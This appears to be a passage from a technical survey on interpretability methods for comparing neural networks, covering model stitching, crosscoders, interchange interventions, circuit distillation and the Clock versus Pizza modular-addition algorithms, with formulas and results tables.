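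Networks with inherited weights allow the cleanest test because they may need no map. *Represented but misread* (2026) joined the lower layers of a base language model directly to the upper layers of its fine-tuned version, and the reverse. Every combination produced fluent text. As a check on the code, cutting at the bottom or top reproduced one of the two original models exactly. However, the combinations' scores did not always fall between those of the original models. With 8 of its 32 layers from the base version, the Apertus model scored 0.59 on a test of discriminating authorship, compared with 0.43 for the base model. The same direct join is the first thing to try when a student network has kept its teacher's coordinates.

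### Carrying features between language models

Chen, Merullo and colleagues (2025) stitched pairs of language models from the same family in *Transferring Features Across Language Models With Model Stitching*. They trained one linear map in each direction by direct matching on general text, with an extra term in the training objective that favors maps that undo each other. The table gives the average loss per token.

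| Pair | Smaller alone | Larger alone | Smaller into larger | Larger into smaller | Larger, to smaller and back |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small and medium | 3.07 | 2.77 | 3.08 | 3.35 | 2.81 |
| Pythia 70M and 160M | 3.60 | 3.14 | 3.99 | 4.21 | 3.29 |
| Gemma 2 2B and 9B | 2.52 | 2.36 | 3.28 | 2.73 | 2.66 |

For GPT-2, the penalty is 0.31 from small into medium and 0.28 from medium into small. A penalty of 0.28 means that the typical probability of the correct next token falls by a factor of 1.3. The last column shows that mapping GPT-2 medium's activations into the smaller model's space and back adds a penalty of only 0.04, so the narrower space can hold nearly everything that medium's later layers use. However, the 0.28 penalty shows that GPT-2 small's later layers still predict less well from those activations than from their own.

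Chen and colleagues also used the maps to transfer individual features. A sparse autoencoder describes a network's activations as a sum of a few features drawn from a long list, where each feature is a direction in the residual stream. Training one takes a lot of computation, but when they started the larger Pythia model's autoencoder from a translated version of the smaller model's, it reached about 90 per cent explained variance with 30 to 50 per cent less computation. A probe trained on the 70M model also worked about as well on translated activations from the 160M model as a probe trained directly on the 160M model.

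Steering vectors, which researchers add to a model's activations to change its behaviour, gave mixed results. Vectors that make one Gemma model answer in a particular language worked in the other model for some languages but not others. Features for sentence structure, such as the last comma in a list, mostly transferred well, while features for meaning tended to transfer either well or hardly at all. An average penalty does not show this split, and a circuit may depend on features from either group.

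These results concern models with the same tokenizer and training data. In *Ventriloquist LLMs*, Gorbett and Jana (2026) joined models from different families and found that linear maps work only in the last one or two layers. Feeding Qwen2.5-7B's mapped final activations into Llama3-8B's output layer gave 68 per cent accuracy on 100 exam questions, compared with 70 for Qwen alone and 58 for Llama alone. Feeding Llama's activations into Qwen's output layer gave 48. Across 34 pairs, the quality of the generated text correlated strongly (0.90) with how many tokens the two models shared. Gorbett and Jana conclude that the models have compatible output spaces, but not that they reason alike.

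For a distilled student, success at the last layer is even less informative, because the training objective nearly guarantees it. Let $h_S$ and $h_T$ be the final activations of student and teacher, and $U_S$ and $U_T$ the matrices that turn them into logits. If the student reproduces the teacher's logits exactly, then $h_SU_S=h_TU_T$, and

$$h_T=h_S\,U_SU_T^{+},$$

where $U_T^{+}$ is the pseudoinverse of $U_T$. (This assumes that no coordinate of $h_T$ is redundant for the output.) A perfect linear stitch therefore exists at the last layer, whatever the student's circuits look like. Only earlier cuts can reveal anything beyond the match in outputs.

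### One dictionary for both networks

Lindsey and colleagues introduced crosscoders in 2024. A crosscoder is a sparse autoencoder that reads the activations of two networks at once. Let $a^A$ and $a^B$ be the two networks' activations on the same token. The crosscoder computes one list of feature strengths $f$ and reconstructs both activations from it:

$$f=\text{ReLU}\bigl(a^AE^A+a^BE^B+b\bigr),\qquad \hat a^A=fD^A+c^A,\qquad \hat a^B=fD^B+c^B.$$

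The encoders $E$ and decoders $D$ are learned matrices. Feature $k$ has a single strength $f_k$ but a separate direction in each network. These directions, $d_k^A$ and $d_k^B$, are row $k$ of $D^A$ and $D^B$ respectively. Training minimises the reconstruction error while keeping most strengths at zero. The networks can differ in width and number of heads because they share only the dictionary.

To decide which network a feature belongs to, researchers compare the lengths of its two directions:

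$$\text{share}_k=\frac{\lVert d_k^B\rVert}{\lVert d_k^A\rVert+\lVert d_k^B\rVert}.$$

A share of 0.5 indicates a shared feature, and a share near 1 indicates a feature of network B alone.

In *Towards Understanding Distilled Reasoning Models*, Baek and Tegmark (2025) applied this to Qwen models of three sizes (1.5, 7 and 14 billion parameters) before and after DeepSeek distilled its R1 reasoning model into them. They trained crosscoders with 32,768 features on the middle layer, using 400 million tokens. Most features had a share near 0.5. Those closest to 1 included features for self-reflection, which fire where the model writes "wait" and corrects itself, and features for checking a calculation. Adding one feature's direction could make a distilled model check its answer to "What is 5-1?" over and over, and adding another's made it reason more briefly.

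The study also ablated features with a share above 0.5 that often fired on words such as "wait" and "therefore". The scores of those words dropped in the distilled models and hardly changed in the base models. This is weaker evidence of a difference than it looks. If ablating a feature means subtracting its direction, the experiment removes less from the base model, because the chosen features have shorter directions there. The study also compares each distilled model only with its base model and never with the teacher, R1, so it can show what changed during distillation but not whether the distilled model now represents self-reflection as R1 does.

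### Features that only seem unique

Baek and Tegmark's training loss penalizes each feature's strength times the length of both its directions. Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025), in *Overcoming Sparsity Artifacts in Crosscoders to Interpret Chat-Tuning*, identify two ways this common penalty can make a shared feature look unique to one network.

They call the first complete shrinkage. Suppose a concept has strength $s$ in a network, its feature fires at strength 1, and $\lambda$ is the weight of the penalty. The best length $d$ for its direction minimises $(s-d)^2+\lambda d$, which gives

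$$d=\max\bigl(0,\;s-\lambda/2\bigr).$$

With $\lambda=0.4$, a concept of strength 1 in the fine-tuned network gets a direction of length 0.8, while the same concept at strength 0.2 in the base network gets length 0. The fine-tuned network's share is then 1 instead of the correct 0.83, even though the base network contains the concept.

The second is latent decoupling, in which the crosscoder uses separate features for the same concept in each network. The penalty for one shared feature, $f(\lVert d^A\rVert+\lVert d^B\rVert)$, equals the penalty for two separate ones, $f\lVert d^A\rVert+f\lVert d^B\rVert$, so it does not favor the shared feature. Minder and colleagues found pairs of features, one supposedly unique to each network, that pointed in exactly the same direction.

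To detect both problems, they measure how well a supposedly unique feature explains the other network's activations. For a feature $k$ that seems to exist only in the chat version of a model, they compute

$$\beta^{\text{base}}=\arg\min_\beta\sum_x\bigl\lVert\beta f_k(x)\,d_k^{\text{chat}}-a^{\text{base}}(x)\bigr\rVert^2$$

and divide it by the same quantity for the chat model's activations. A ratio near 0 means the feature really is specific to the chat model, and a ratio near 1 means it is equally present in both. In Gemma 2 2B, the standard crosscoder found 3,176 features that appeared only in the chat version, and most of them failed this test.

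BatchTopK, a different sparsity rule, largely solved the problem. It keeps a fixed number of the strongest features per batch instead of penalising length. Minder and colleagues checked the result by adding features to the base model's activations and running the chat model's later layers on the sum. This stitches the two models together without a map between their activations. The half of the features that looked most specific to the chat model closed 50 per cent of the gap to the chat model's predictions over the first nine tokens of a response, and the other half closed 6 per cent. With the standard penalty, ranking features by length made no useful difference to how much of the gap each half closed.

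Crosscoders can also miss features that are unique to one network. According to Jiralerspong and Bricken (2026), in *Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders*, training favours shared features and learns unique ones late because each feature helps to reconstruct both networks' activations. They reserved some features for each network, which on artificial data recovered more of the unique concepts but also produced more false ones. *Sparse Crosscoders for diffing MoEs and Dense models* (2026) instead reserves some features as shared and penalises them less.

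Jiralerspong and Bricken tested features that seemed unique to Llama or Qwen by translating each one into the other model with a separately trained linear stitch and comparing its effect on the text. They count a failed transfer as strong evidence that the feature is unique. But few directions carry over between model families in the middle layers, so a shared feature could also fail this test.

*ChronoLens* (2026), which uses crosscoders to study language change, also trains a null crosscoder with the same data and settings. It accepts the real crosscoder's results only if the real one finds at least twice as many specific features as the null. For two networks, a natural null would be a pair of training runs that differ only in their random seed. The number of features that appear unique to one seed would show how many to expect without distillation.

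A shared feature can also be an artefact. Because the crosscoder computes one strength from both networks together, a feature may seem to fire in both when only one of them drives it. *SharedSAE* (Ognev, Vasson and colleagues, 2026) compared shared dictionaries for four language models of about a billion parameters, each from a different family. An earlier method, SPARC, had the highest correlations between models when the active features were selected using all four models together. When they were selected separately for each model, SPARC fell behind the paper's own method, which had been trained partly with one model's selection applied to all four. The new method's correlations were then 1.8 times as high as those between dictionaries trained separately and matched afterwards. Computing features from each network alone is therefore a basic check on any claim that two networks share a feature.

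### A crosscoder with the teacher included

In *Understanding On-Policy Distillation*, Yu, Ye and colleagues (2026) trained crosscoders on three networks at once: a student before on-policy distillation, the same student afterwards, and its teacher. In this kind of distillation, the student writes its own answers and the teacher scores every token. The student had 1.5 billion parameters and was itself already a distilled model. The researchers compared three teachers, two of which had 7 billion parameters.

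No feature was specific to the student after distillation. The two larger teachers had 42 and 30 features of their own, and the student acquired none of them. Its share of those features was 0.19 both before and after distillation. Firing rates changed by less than a fifth for more than 98 per cent of the features the student used often. The largest changes came where the student selects how to continue. After distillation from one teacher, a feature for "Wait" fired 35 per cent less often than in the original student. In that teacher, it fired 34 per cent less often than in the original student.

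Yu and colleagues conclude that this kind of distillation mostly changes how often a student uses features it already shares with its teacher. This does not contradict Baek and Tegmark, who studied an earlier stage of training, when the base model learned from R1's written answers. Yu and colleagues found no new features, but the student's activations changed by only 7 to 12 per cent of their length, and a crosscoder that favours shared features could easily miss a small new one.

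### From a layer to its heads

A stitch can narrow down the depth at which a computation happens. Suppose the penalty on indirect object sentences is high when the cut in A comes after layer 7 and close to zero when it comes after layer 8. Layer 8 of A must then add information that B's later layers need for the task, or put that information into a linear form. That still leaves the layer's 12 heads and MLP as candidates. B's later layers receive only their sum, so the penalty would be the same if a different head in layer 8 had written the name.

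A shared feature also does not have to play the same role in both networks. Chen and colleagues translated a feature from GPT-2 small to GPT-2 medium. In GPT-2 small, the feature switches off a later attention head by making the head attend to the first token. In GPT-2 medium, it did the same to one head but also had the opposite effect on attention, which they could not explain.

Features do offer a way to list heads without pairing them. Since the residual stream is a sum, the input to feature $k$ from network A splits into one term per component:

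$$a^A e_k^A=\sum_{c}o_c\,e_k^A,$$

where $o_c$ is what component $c$ writes to the stream, $e_k^A$ is column $k$ of the encoder $E^A$, and the sum includes the initial token encoding. The same split for network B gives a second list, and the two lists show which heads in each network write the same feature.

The lists are only as reliable as the encoders. Yu and colleagues found that when two networks have nearly identical activations, training determines the sum of their encoders but leaves the difference close to its random starting value. In that case, head scores computed from one encoder alone would be partly noise. The scores also measure only what a head writes directly, and a head may write a feature that no later component uses for the task.

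## Testing components by intervention

Two heads in different networks can write the same feature to the residual stream even though only one network uses it. To find out what a network uses, a researcher has to change a component and see how the output changes. Researchers can do this in each network separately, without pairing any heads first.

### Matching components by causal role

Matching by causal role starts from a job description instead of a head. For two networks that perform the indirect object task, the steps are:

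1. Define the function in terms that both networks share, such as tokens. A name mover, for example, attends from the last token to the name that occurs once and raises that name's score.
2. Score every head in both networks against the definition, using the same prompts.
3. Ablate the high scorers in each network, and compare the damage with that from ablating equally many low scorers in the same layers.
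4. Repeat the ablation on a task that should not need the function, such as the greater-than task.
5. Copy the high scorers' activations from a prompt with a different answer, and check that the output changes as the definition predicts.

If the high-scoring heads in both networks pass, the networks share the function, even if one uses a single head in layer 9 and the other uses three heads in layer 4. The last three steps are needed because a head can fit the definition but contribute nothing, or be so generally useful that removing it damages every task.

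The kind of error that removing a component causes is more informative than the size of the drop in accuracy. Suppose a network's input states that the coin is in Box B and the map is in Box D, and the network must output what Box D contains. One head might find the right box and another might copy out its contents, and removing either might lower accuracy by 10 percentage points. Without the first head, the network would tend to output an object from the wrong box, while without the second it might output something that is in no box.

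*Characterize Then Distill* (Saha Roy, 2026) applied most of these steps to Qwen3-14B, a language model with 1,600 heads, as it assigned diagnosis codes to hospital discharge summaries. The model writes a code one token at a time, so the margin of each choice over its competitors can be measured. Ablating the eight top-ranked heads for a code's first letter, which indicates the broad clinical area, removed 62 per cent of that margin, while ablating eight random heads removed almost none. Copying the top eight heads' outputs into the model's run on another patient's summary restored 67 per cent of the original choice.

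Two controls make these results more convincing. In the first, Saha Roy ran the ranking at positions in ordinary prose where the model was not choosing a code, and the ranking still flagged 309 heads as helpful and 282 as harmful. The final ranking therefore subtracts each head's score at such positions. The second control tested a head that attends to a similar code mentioned earlier in the model's reasoning. Blocking that attention removed the head's whole effect, while blocking its attention to comparable text removed none of it.

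### Interchange interventions

A formal version of the copying step, called an interchange intervention, can test a whole algorithm. *Causal Abstractions of Neural Networks* (2021) used it to compare a neural network with a hand-written program. The researcher writes down an algorithm with named variables, proposes where the network stores each one, and makes the same swap in the algorithm and the network.

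For the indirect object task, one candidate algorithm finds the repeated name and outputs the other one. Suppose the base sentence mentions Mary and John and repeats John, so the answer is Mary. A source sentence mentions Anna and Mary and repeats Mary, so the answer is Anna. If we replace the value of the variable "repeated name" in the base with its value from the source, the algorithm outputs the name in the base sentence that isn't Mary, which is John.

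The researcher then copies the activation that supposedly stores this variable from the network's run on the source into its run on the base. If the network now outputs "John", the activation behaves like the repeated name. If it outputs "Anna", the activation carries the source's answer. If it still outputs "Mary", the activation has too little influence to change the answer.

*Causal Abstraction* (2023) defines interchange intervention accuracy as the share of swaps after which network and algorithm agree. With $N$ the network, $L$ the location, $A$ the algorithm and $V$ the variable, the accuracy over $n$ pairs of a base $b$ and a source $s$ is

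$$\text{IIA}=\frac1n\sum_{(b,s)}\mathbf 1\bigl[N_{L\leftarrow L(s)}(b)=A_{V\leftarrow V(s)}(b)\bigr].$$

The choice of pairs affects the score. If the swap should leave the answer unchanged in half the pairs, a location that does nothing scores 0.5 in a network that performs the task perfectly. Using only pairs whose answer should change avoids this.

A researcher can compare two networks without matching their heads to each other by testing each network against the same algorithm, with locations for the algorithm's variables chosen separately in each. High accuracy for every variable in both networks is evidence that both implement the algorithm.

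This approach needs a candidate algorithm, and *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (2025) notes that there is no systematic way to choose which ones to test. Sun and Toneva (2026) point out in *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* that agreement with a proposed algorithm is necessary but doesn't guarantee that the network implements it. They cite *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* as showing that one circuit can fit several algorithms and that one algorithm can fit several circuits. The risk of a misleading match grows with the freedom to choose where in the network to look for the algorithm's variables. Distributed alignment search, for instance, uses gradient descent to find a suitable direction in the activations, so a variable no longer has to belong to any particular unit or head.

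### Patching from one network into another

A more direct test copies activations between the two networks. *Weight Patching* (2026) describes the simplest case, a base model and a specialised version of it. Both models receive the same input, and one component's activation in the specialised model replaces the same component's activation in the base model. If the specialised behaviour appears, that component's activation is enough to produce it. This works without a map between components only because the two models' components already correspond, one model being derived from the other.

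Other pairs need a trained map, as in stitching. *Patchscopes* (2024) patched activations between two sizes of the same model family through an affine map. The precision of the top-ranked token reached 0.7 for the Vicuna models and 0.8 for Pythia, and patching into early layers of the larger model worked best.

Stitching replaces the receiver's whole activation. Grant (2025), in *Model Alignment Search*, replaces only part of it. Let $h_A$ and $h_B$ be the two networks' activations, $Q_A$ and $Q_B$ learned rotations (with a scale factor), and $D$ a matrix that keeps the first few coordinates and sets the others to zero. For networks of equal width, the patched activation in B is

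$$h_B'=\bigl(h_BQ_B(I-D)+h_AQ_AD\bigr)Q_B^{-1}.$$

The first term keeps what B already had, and the second inserts the chosen part of A. Grant trains the rotations on swaps in both directions and within each network, and reports the accuracy of the worst direction.

Grant tested this on small networks whose task was to read up to 20 items and produce the same number of response tokens. A rank-2 stitching map between recurrent networks with different seeds was almost perfect, while the partial swap needed about four dimensions. Stitching is easier because it needs only one suitable vector for each answer, whereas the partial swap has to work with the rest of B's activation.

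The method also revealed a difference that CKA did not. A recurrent network and a two-layer transformer had fairly similar hidden states according to CKA, but swapping those states between the networks transferred little of the behaviour. Grant explains that the transformer recomputes the count at every step, whereas the recurrent network carries it forward, so changing the count at one step doesn't have the same effect in the transformer.

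In another comparison, recurrent networks learned to reproduce a count exactly, to give its remainder after division by 4, or to round it to the nearest multiple of 3. Interchange interventions within each network supported an algorithm with a single number variable, but this variable transferred less well between networks trained on different tasks. Only patching between networks reveals such differences in encoding. Because networks can encode the same variable differently, a failed transfer is not enough to reject a shared algorithm.

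### Training a student on its teacher's circuit

*Circuit Distillation* combines ablation with training. The goal is to give a student model its teacher's circuit by pairing the two models' heads and making the paired heads more alike. The teacher is a Llama 3 model with 8 billion parameters, and the students have 1 and 3 billion. One task is to identify which object is in a given box, where guessing would score 0.14. The other is to infer what a character in a short story believes, given what the character could see.

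The method has four steps:

1. Find the heads that matter for the task in the teacher and the student, using forms of activation patching.
2. Ablate each of these heads, and record the network's performance.
3. Map each student head to the teacher head with the most similar ablation impact.
4. Train the student's circuit heads, which make up 11 to 15 per cent of all its heads, and keep most other weights frozen.

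The training loss is

$$\mathcal L=\mathcal L_{\text{task}}+\lambda\sum_{\text{pairs}}(1-\text{CKA}),$$

with $\lambda=0.5$. The first term trains the student on the teacher's answers. The second rewards each student head for arranging the inputs as its partner does. The researchers compute CKA on each head's output before the output matrix $W_O$, where the score depends on the head's arbitrary internal coordinates.

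The table gives the full student's accuracy, then its accuracy with only the circuit's heads active. The teacher scores 0.85 and 0.81 on boxes, and 0.76 on both measures for beliefs.

| Training | Boxes, 1B | Boxes, 3B | Beliefs, 1B | Beliefs, 3B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.68 / 0.65 | 0.72 / 0.70 | 0.55 / 0.54 | 0.58 / 0.56 |
| All weights, teacher's answers | 0.75 / 0.66 | 0.78 / 0.71 | 0.60 / 0.55 | 0.63 / 0.56 |
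| All weights, teacher's probabilities | 0.76 / 0.66 | 0.78 / 0.71 | 0.61 / 0.55 | 0.63 / 0.58 |
| Circuit heads, teacher's answers | 0.73 / 0.69 | 0.77 / 0.75 | 0.59 / 0.55 | 0.62 / 0.57 |
| Circuit heads, CKA alone | 0.68 / 0.68 | 0.73 / 0.72 | 0.52 / 0.47 | 0.55 / 0.55 |
| Circuit heads, answers and CKA, random pairs | 0.58 / 0.54 | 0.63 / 0.61 | 0.49 / 0.44 | 0.49 / 0.41 |
| Circuit heads, answers and CKA, whole layers | 0.74 / 0.71 | 0.79 / 0.78 | 0.59 / 0.59 | 0.63 / 0.60 |
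| Circuit heads, answers and CKA, mapped heads | 0.77 / 0.73 | 0.82 / 0.79 | 0.64 / 0.61 | 0.65 / 0.65 |

Mapped heads give the best result in every column. Training each head to match a random partner leaves the student worse than no training at all. The whole-layer control is more demanding. It applies CKA to the combined output of all the heads in a layer, pairs layers at the same relative depth, and uses no head mapping.

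Training the mapped heads gave full-model accuracy 0.02 to 0.05 higher than training whole layers. The difference is statistically significant for both students on boxes and for the smaller one on beliefs ($p$ from 0.004 to 0.042), but not for the larger one on beliefs ($p=0.19$). These tests treat the trained networks as fixed, so they don't show how much the results would vary if training were repeated. Some inconsistencies in the reporting are also as large as the smallest margin. For the 1B student on beliefs, the paper's main table gives whole-layer training a score of 0.59, while its appendix gives 0.61.

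Higher accuracy doesn't show that the student acquired the teacher's mechanism, so the researchers measured CKA for the 34 mapped pairs in the 1B student trained on boxes. On new prompts, the pairs' average CKA rose from 0.37 to 0.71, compared with 0.41 after training on answers alone and 0.45 after whole-layer training. CKA between the student's heads and other heads in the teacher's circuit stayed between 0.30 and 0.35. These results confirm that the training worked as intended and that its effect was specific to the chosen pairs. They are weak evidence of a shared mechanism, because the training maximised CKA.

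The other two checks measure quantities the loss did not target directly. The first is the student heads' attention to the correct object. In the three pairs most involved in fetching the object, it rose from 0.37 to 0.56, compared with 0.44 after training on answers alone. The second check scores each head by how much patching it lowers the probability of the right answer. The rank correlation of these scores between student heads and their partners rose from 0.18 to 0.55, compared with 0.27 after training on answers alone.

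The rank correlation is the paper's best evidence that causal roles became more alike, but it comes from only 34 pairs. Its approximate 95 per cent confidence intervals are therefore wide: −0.17 to 0.49 for the initial value and 0.26 to 0.75 for the final one. It also covers only heads already selected for the circuit, so range restriction makes it unsafe to compare with a correlation over all heads.

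The mapping was supposed to pair heads of similar causal importance, but the initial value of 0.18 shows that the paired heads' patching scores were barely related before training. Much of the final agreement therefore probably came from the training itself.

### What the ablation mapping matches

The mapping has a flaw in its arithmetic. Let $P_S$ be the student's performance with all its heads, $P_{S\setminus h}$ its performance without head $h$, and $P_{T\setminus k}$ the teacher's performance without head $k$. The method subtracts both ablated scores from the student's baseline and compares the results:

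$$\bigl|(P_S-P_{S\setminus h})-(P_S-P_{T\setminus k})\bigr|=\bigl|P_{T\setminus k}-P_{S\setminus h}\bigr|.$$

The method measures the impact of removing a head from either network against a common baseline, the student's accuracy. The stated purpose is to find teacher heads whose removal causes a similar drop relative to the student's performance. But the baseline cancels when two impacts are compared, so the method pairs heads whose removal leaves the two networks equally accurate, even if one network lost far more accuracy than the other. On the box task, the teacher starts at an accuracy of 0.85 and the 3B student at 0.72, so every teacher head's impact comes out 0.13 too low. With the 1B student, it comes out 0.17 too low.

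An invented example shows the consequences. The teacher has three heads:

| Teacher head | Job | Accuracy without it | Real drop from 0.85 | Impact from the student's 0.72 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| T1 | Copies out the object | 0.80 | 0.05 | −0.08 |
| T2 | Finds the box | 0.67 | 0.18 | 0.05 |
| T3 | Follows punctuation | 0.84 | 0.01 | −0.12 |

In the student, head S1 copies out the object, with a drop of 0.05, and head S2 finds the box, with a drop of 0.17. If we measure each network from its own baseline, S1 correctly maps to T1 and S2 to T2. If we measure both networks from the student's baseline, S1 maps to T2, because both have an impact of 0.05. S2 also maps to T2, the closest of three poor matches. Neither head maps to T1, even though S1 does the same job.

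More generally, suppose that removing any single teacher head lowers accuracy by at most 0.13. Then every student head whose removal doesn't improve the student will map to the same teacher head, the one whose removal lowers accuracy most. This can't have happened completely in the experiment, because a rank correlation needs several different teacher heads, but the shift pushes the mapping in that direction.

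Even with a corrected baseline, heads could be mismatched, because heads with different roles can cause the same drop in accuracy. If removing T2 also lowered accuracy by 0.05, the head that finds the box and the head that copies out its contents would have the same score. Near-ties are likely in practice. If 30 heads have drops spread between 0 and 0.03, heads next to each other in the ranking differ by about 0.001, or one question in a thousand. The choice of partner would then depend mostly on which questions the researcher happened to use.

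The mapping works much better than random pairs, but that comparison alone shows only that some pairings are bad. One possible explanation is that the shift favours teacher heads with large effects, which are useful for any student head to imitate. A control could test this by pairing student heads at random with the teacher's most influential heads. Other useful controls would match heads by attention pattern or by initial CKA.

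### Where the mechanism ends up

Saha Roy's distillation experiments are another reason to distrust a mapping made before training. The method also trains a student on its teacher's attention, but it averages that attention over the 40 top-ranked heads in each network, so it doesn't need to pair heads. After training, it ranks the student's heads again and tests whether the new top 40 can transfer a decision to another patient's summary. The choice between two similar codes improved most.

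In SmolLM3-3B, a student from a different model family, the top heads restored 0.416 of this choice before training. They restored 0.476 after ordinary distillation on the teacher's reasoning text, and 0.771 after the attention training. Saha Roy then varied which 40 student heads the training supervised:

| Supervised heads in SmolLM3-3B | Share of the choice restored |
|---|---|
| Top 40 | 0.789 and 0.774 |
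| The 40 that most oppose the choice | 0.841 and 0.835 |
| 40 random heads | 0.585 |

Supervising the heads that opposed the choice worked at least as well as supervising those that supported it. After training on the opposing heads, the mechanism ended up in other heads, and the new top 40 included at most one supervised head. Across all versions, 27 to 38 of the new top 40 had been in the untrained student's top 40.

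A student head can therefore receive the training signal without becoming the head that performs the task. The choice of teacher heads mattered more. When the target came from unselected teacher heads, SmolLM3-3B restored only 0.407 to 0.464. When the loss supervised its top heads at random positions in the text, it restored 0.304, less than before training.

The result did not hold for Qwen3-4B, a student from the same family as the teacher. Its top heads already restored 0.788 before training, and supervising the opposing heads reduced this to 0.717. The freedom to choose almost any heads may therefore exist only in students that start without the mechanism. Attention training also did not detectably improve performance on the coding task itself compared with ordinary distillation at the same numerical precision.

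*Circuit Distillation* freezes most weights outside the circuit, so the mechanism is less able to move elsewhere. Even so, after training, 2 of the 20 most important heads at the final position were outside the trained circuit.

Inherited heads keep their roles more often, though not always. In *Retrieval-Aware Distillation for Transformer-SSM Hybrids*, Bick, Xing and Gu (2026) ranked the 512 heads of Llama-3.2-1B on looking up a value stored under a key. They copied the top 20 into a student and replaced the other 492 with recurrent heads, which summarise earlier text in a fixed-size state. After distillation, the student looked up 99.3 per cent of values correctly, compared with 13.2 per cent for a student with no attention heads.

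They then ablated the student's heads one at a time and called a head critical if accuracy fell below 0.7 without it. Eleven of the 20 inherited heads were critical, compared with 5 of the 492 replacements. Whether a head was inherited was therefore a good guide to its role, but nine inherited heads were no longer critical on their own. One replacement had become indispensable, and ablating it reduced accuracy to 0.016.

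The ranking of the teacher's heads offers a partial explanation. The teacher's accuracy was 0.168 without the 20th-ranked head and 0.181 without the 40th, so the cut-off at 20 separated heads with nearly equal scores. Both accuracies are surprisingly low for a teacher that normally reaches 0.993. Either removing any one of 40 heads almost destroys retrieval, or the ranking used a harder version of the task, in which case the teacher's and student's scores are not on the same scale.

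### Backup heads and the size of a circuit

GPT-2's backup name movers partly hide the effect of ablating its name movers. In a more extreme case, either of two heads can supply the correct name on its own. Removing only one does not reduce performance, so both have an influence score of zero.

The remedy is to test sets of heads. In *Same behavior, different mechanism*, He, Wu and colleagues (2026) did this for the indirect object task in GPT-2 small and five models of the same architecture that differed from one another only in random seed. They took the 14 most influential heads in each model and tested all 16,384 subsets on 2,048 pairs of prompts. They replaced each subset's activations on one prompt with those from the second and measured how often this made the model give the second prompt's answer. They defined circuit size as the number of heads in the smallest subset for which this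 success rate exceeds a threshold.

GPT-2 small needed three heads and each of the other five models needed two, although all six were 98.9 to 99.8 per cent accurate. When He and colleagues searched all 144 heads for smaller circuits, no single head or pair was enough in GPT-2 small, and exactly one pair was enough in each of the others. The five models were trained with a different recipe from GPT-2 small, so this difference may not be due to chance in training. But at a stricter threshold of 0.95, models that differed only in seed also needed either two or three heads.

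Circuit size is sensitive to the threshold. At a threshold of 95 per cent, a pair of heads that succeeds 94.9 per cent of the time fails, and one that succeeds 95.1 per cent of the time passes. In one model, the size went from two to three and back during the second half of training, with no matching change in accuracy. Comparing success rates directly avoids this jump. He and colleagues also show that establishing a claim about circuit size takes more interventions when the best subset's success rate is closer to the threshold, and that halving the gap quadruples the number needed.

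The circuit can also depend on the wording of the prompts. Bayat Makou and colleagues cite work from 2026 in which different sentence templates for the indirect object task gave systematically different circuits in GPT-2 small, Pythia-160M and Gemma 2 2B. A comparison of two networks should therefore use the same templates, preferably several, for both.

### Modular addition as one algorithm or two

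Researchers can agree on every measurement and still disagree about whether two networks share an algorithm. The best-studied example is modular addition, in which numbers wrap around as they do on a clock, so three hours after 10 o'clock is 1 o'clock. In *The Clock and the Pizza*, Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023) trained small transformers to add numbers modulo 59 and compared a standard model with one whose attention was fixed to be uniform.

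Both models place the numbers on circles. On one circle, the number $a$ sits at the angle $wa$, where $w=2\pi k/p$, $p$ is the modulus and $k$ is a whole number. The standard model uses what the paper calls the Clock algorithm. It multiplies the coordinates of the two inputs to add their angles, and gives each candidate answer $c$ the logit

$$\cos\bigl(w(a+b-c)\bigr).$$

The uniform-attention model averages the two points instead, which the paper calls the Pizza algorithm. The midpoint is

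$$\cos\!\left(\frac{w(a-b)}{2}\right)\left(\cos\frac{w(a+b)}{2},\;\sin\frac{w(a+b)}{2}\right).$$

Its direction reveals the sum, but its distance from the centre depends on the difference between the inputs. After further steps that require only absolute values, the logit is

$$\left|\cos\!\left(\frac{w(a-b)}{2}\right)\right|\cos\bigl(w(a+b-c)\bigr).$$

On an ordinary clock face with $k=1$, both $10+3$ and $0+1$ give 1. The Clock algorithm gives the correct answer a logit of 1 in both cases, while the Pizza algorithm gives it 0.26 for $10+3$ and 0.97 for $0+1$. For $7+1$, the inputs are opposite each other, so their midpoint is at the centre and the Pizza algorithm gives every answer a logit of zero. The network compensates by using several circles with different values of $k$. The uniform-attention model was 32.8 per cent accurate with one circle and 91.4 per cent with three.

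Zhong and colleagues used two measures to tell the Clock and Pizza algorithms apart. The first is the cosine similarity between the logit's gradients with respect to the two inputs, which should be close to 1 for Pizza. It was 0.99 in the uniform-attention model and 0.33 in the standard one. The second is how much the correct answer's logit varies among inputs with the same difference $a-b$, relative to its overall variation. This should be low for Pizza, and it was 0.17 in the uniform-attention model and 0.85 in the standard one. On single circles, the Pizza formula explained 99 per cent of the variance in the uniform-attention model's logits, compared with 75 per cent for the Clock formula.

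McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues (2025), in *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks*, argue that both are versions of one abstract algorithm. It resembles the Chinese remainder theorem, which identifies a number from its remainders. For example, 10 is the only number below 91 that leaves a remainder of 3 when divided by 7 and a remainder of 10 when divided by 13. Each remainder narrows the answer to a set of evenly spaced numbers, and the two sets share only one number in that range.

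A prime modulus such as 59 has no such exact sets, so the networks use approximate ones. A first-layer neuron responds to a wave of one frequency in each input, and fires when the answer belongs to a set of numbers that are close together on that frequency's circle. Together, neurons with several different frequencies pick out the answer. McCracken and colleagues found this pattern in Clock models, Pizza models and plain MLPs with one to four layers. In many settings, they could replace the neurons with fitted waves and keep the network's accuracy. Later layers of transformers needed terms beyond the simplest version of this description.

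Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues (2025), in *On the geometry and topology of representations*, reject the claim that architectures with uniform and trainable attention learn different circuits. They grouped all the neurons that belong to each representation and compared the shapes these groups form across hundreds of circuits. They conclude that both architectures implement the same algorithm through geometrically equivalent representations.

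The logits of the two models measured by Zhong and colleagues do depend differently on $a-b$, and this difference still has to be explained. Under causal abstraction, whether two networks share an algorithm depends on which variables the algorithm contains, so a claim that they do is incomplete without those variables. If a variable records which approximate set the answer belongs to, both models could pass the intervention test. If a variable is the full angle sum immediately after attention, only the Clock model should pass. An algorithm with no internal variables specifies only inputs and outputs, so any two networks that always give the right answer implement it.

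The coarser description is enough to predict that both networks combine several frequencies. A researcher needs the finer description to predict which sums a damaged network will get wrong, because a Pizza model with one circle fails when the two inputs are nearly opposite each other on that circle, while a Clock model does not.

### Networks with known circuits

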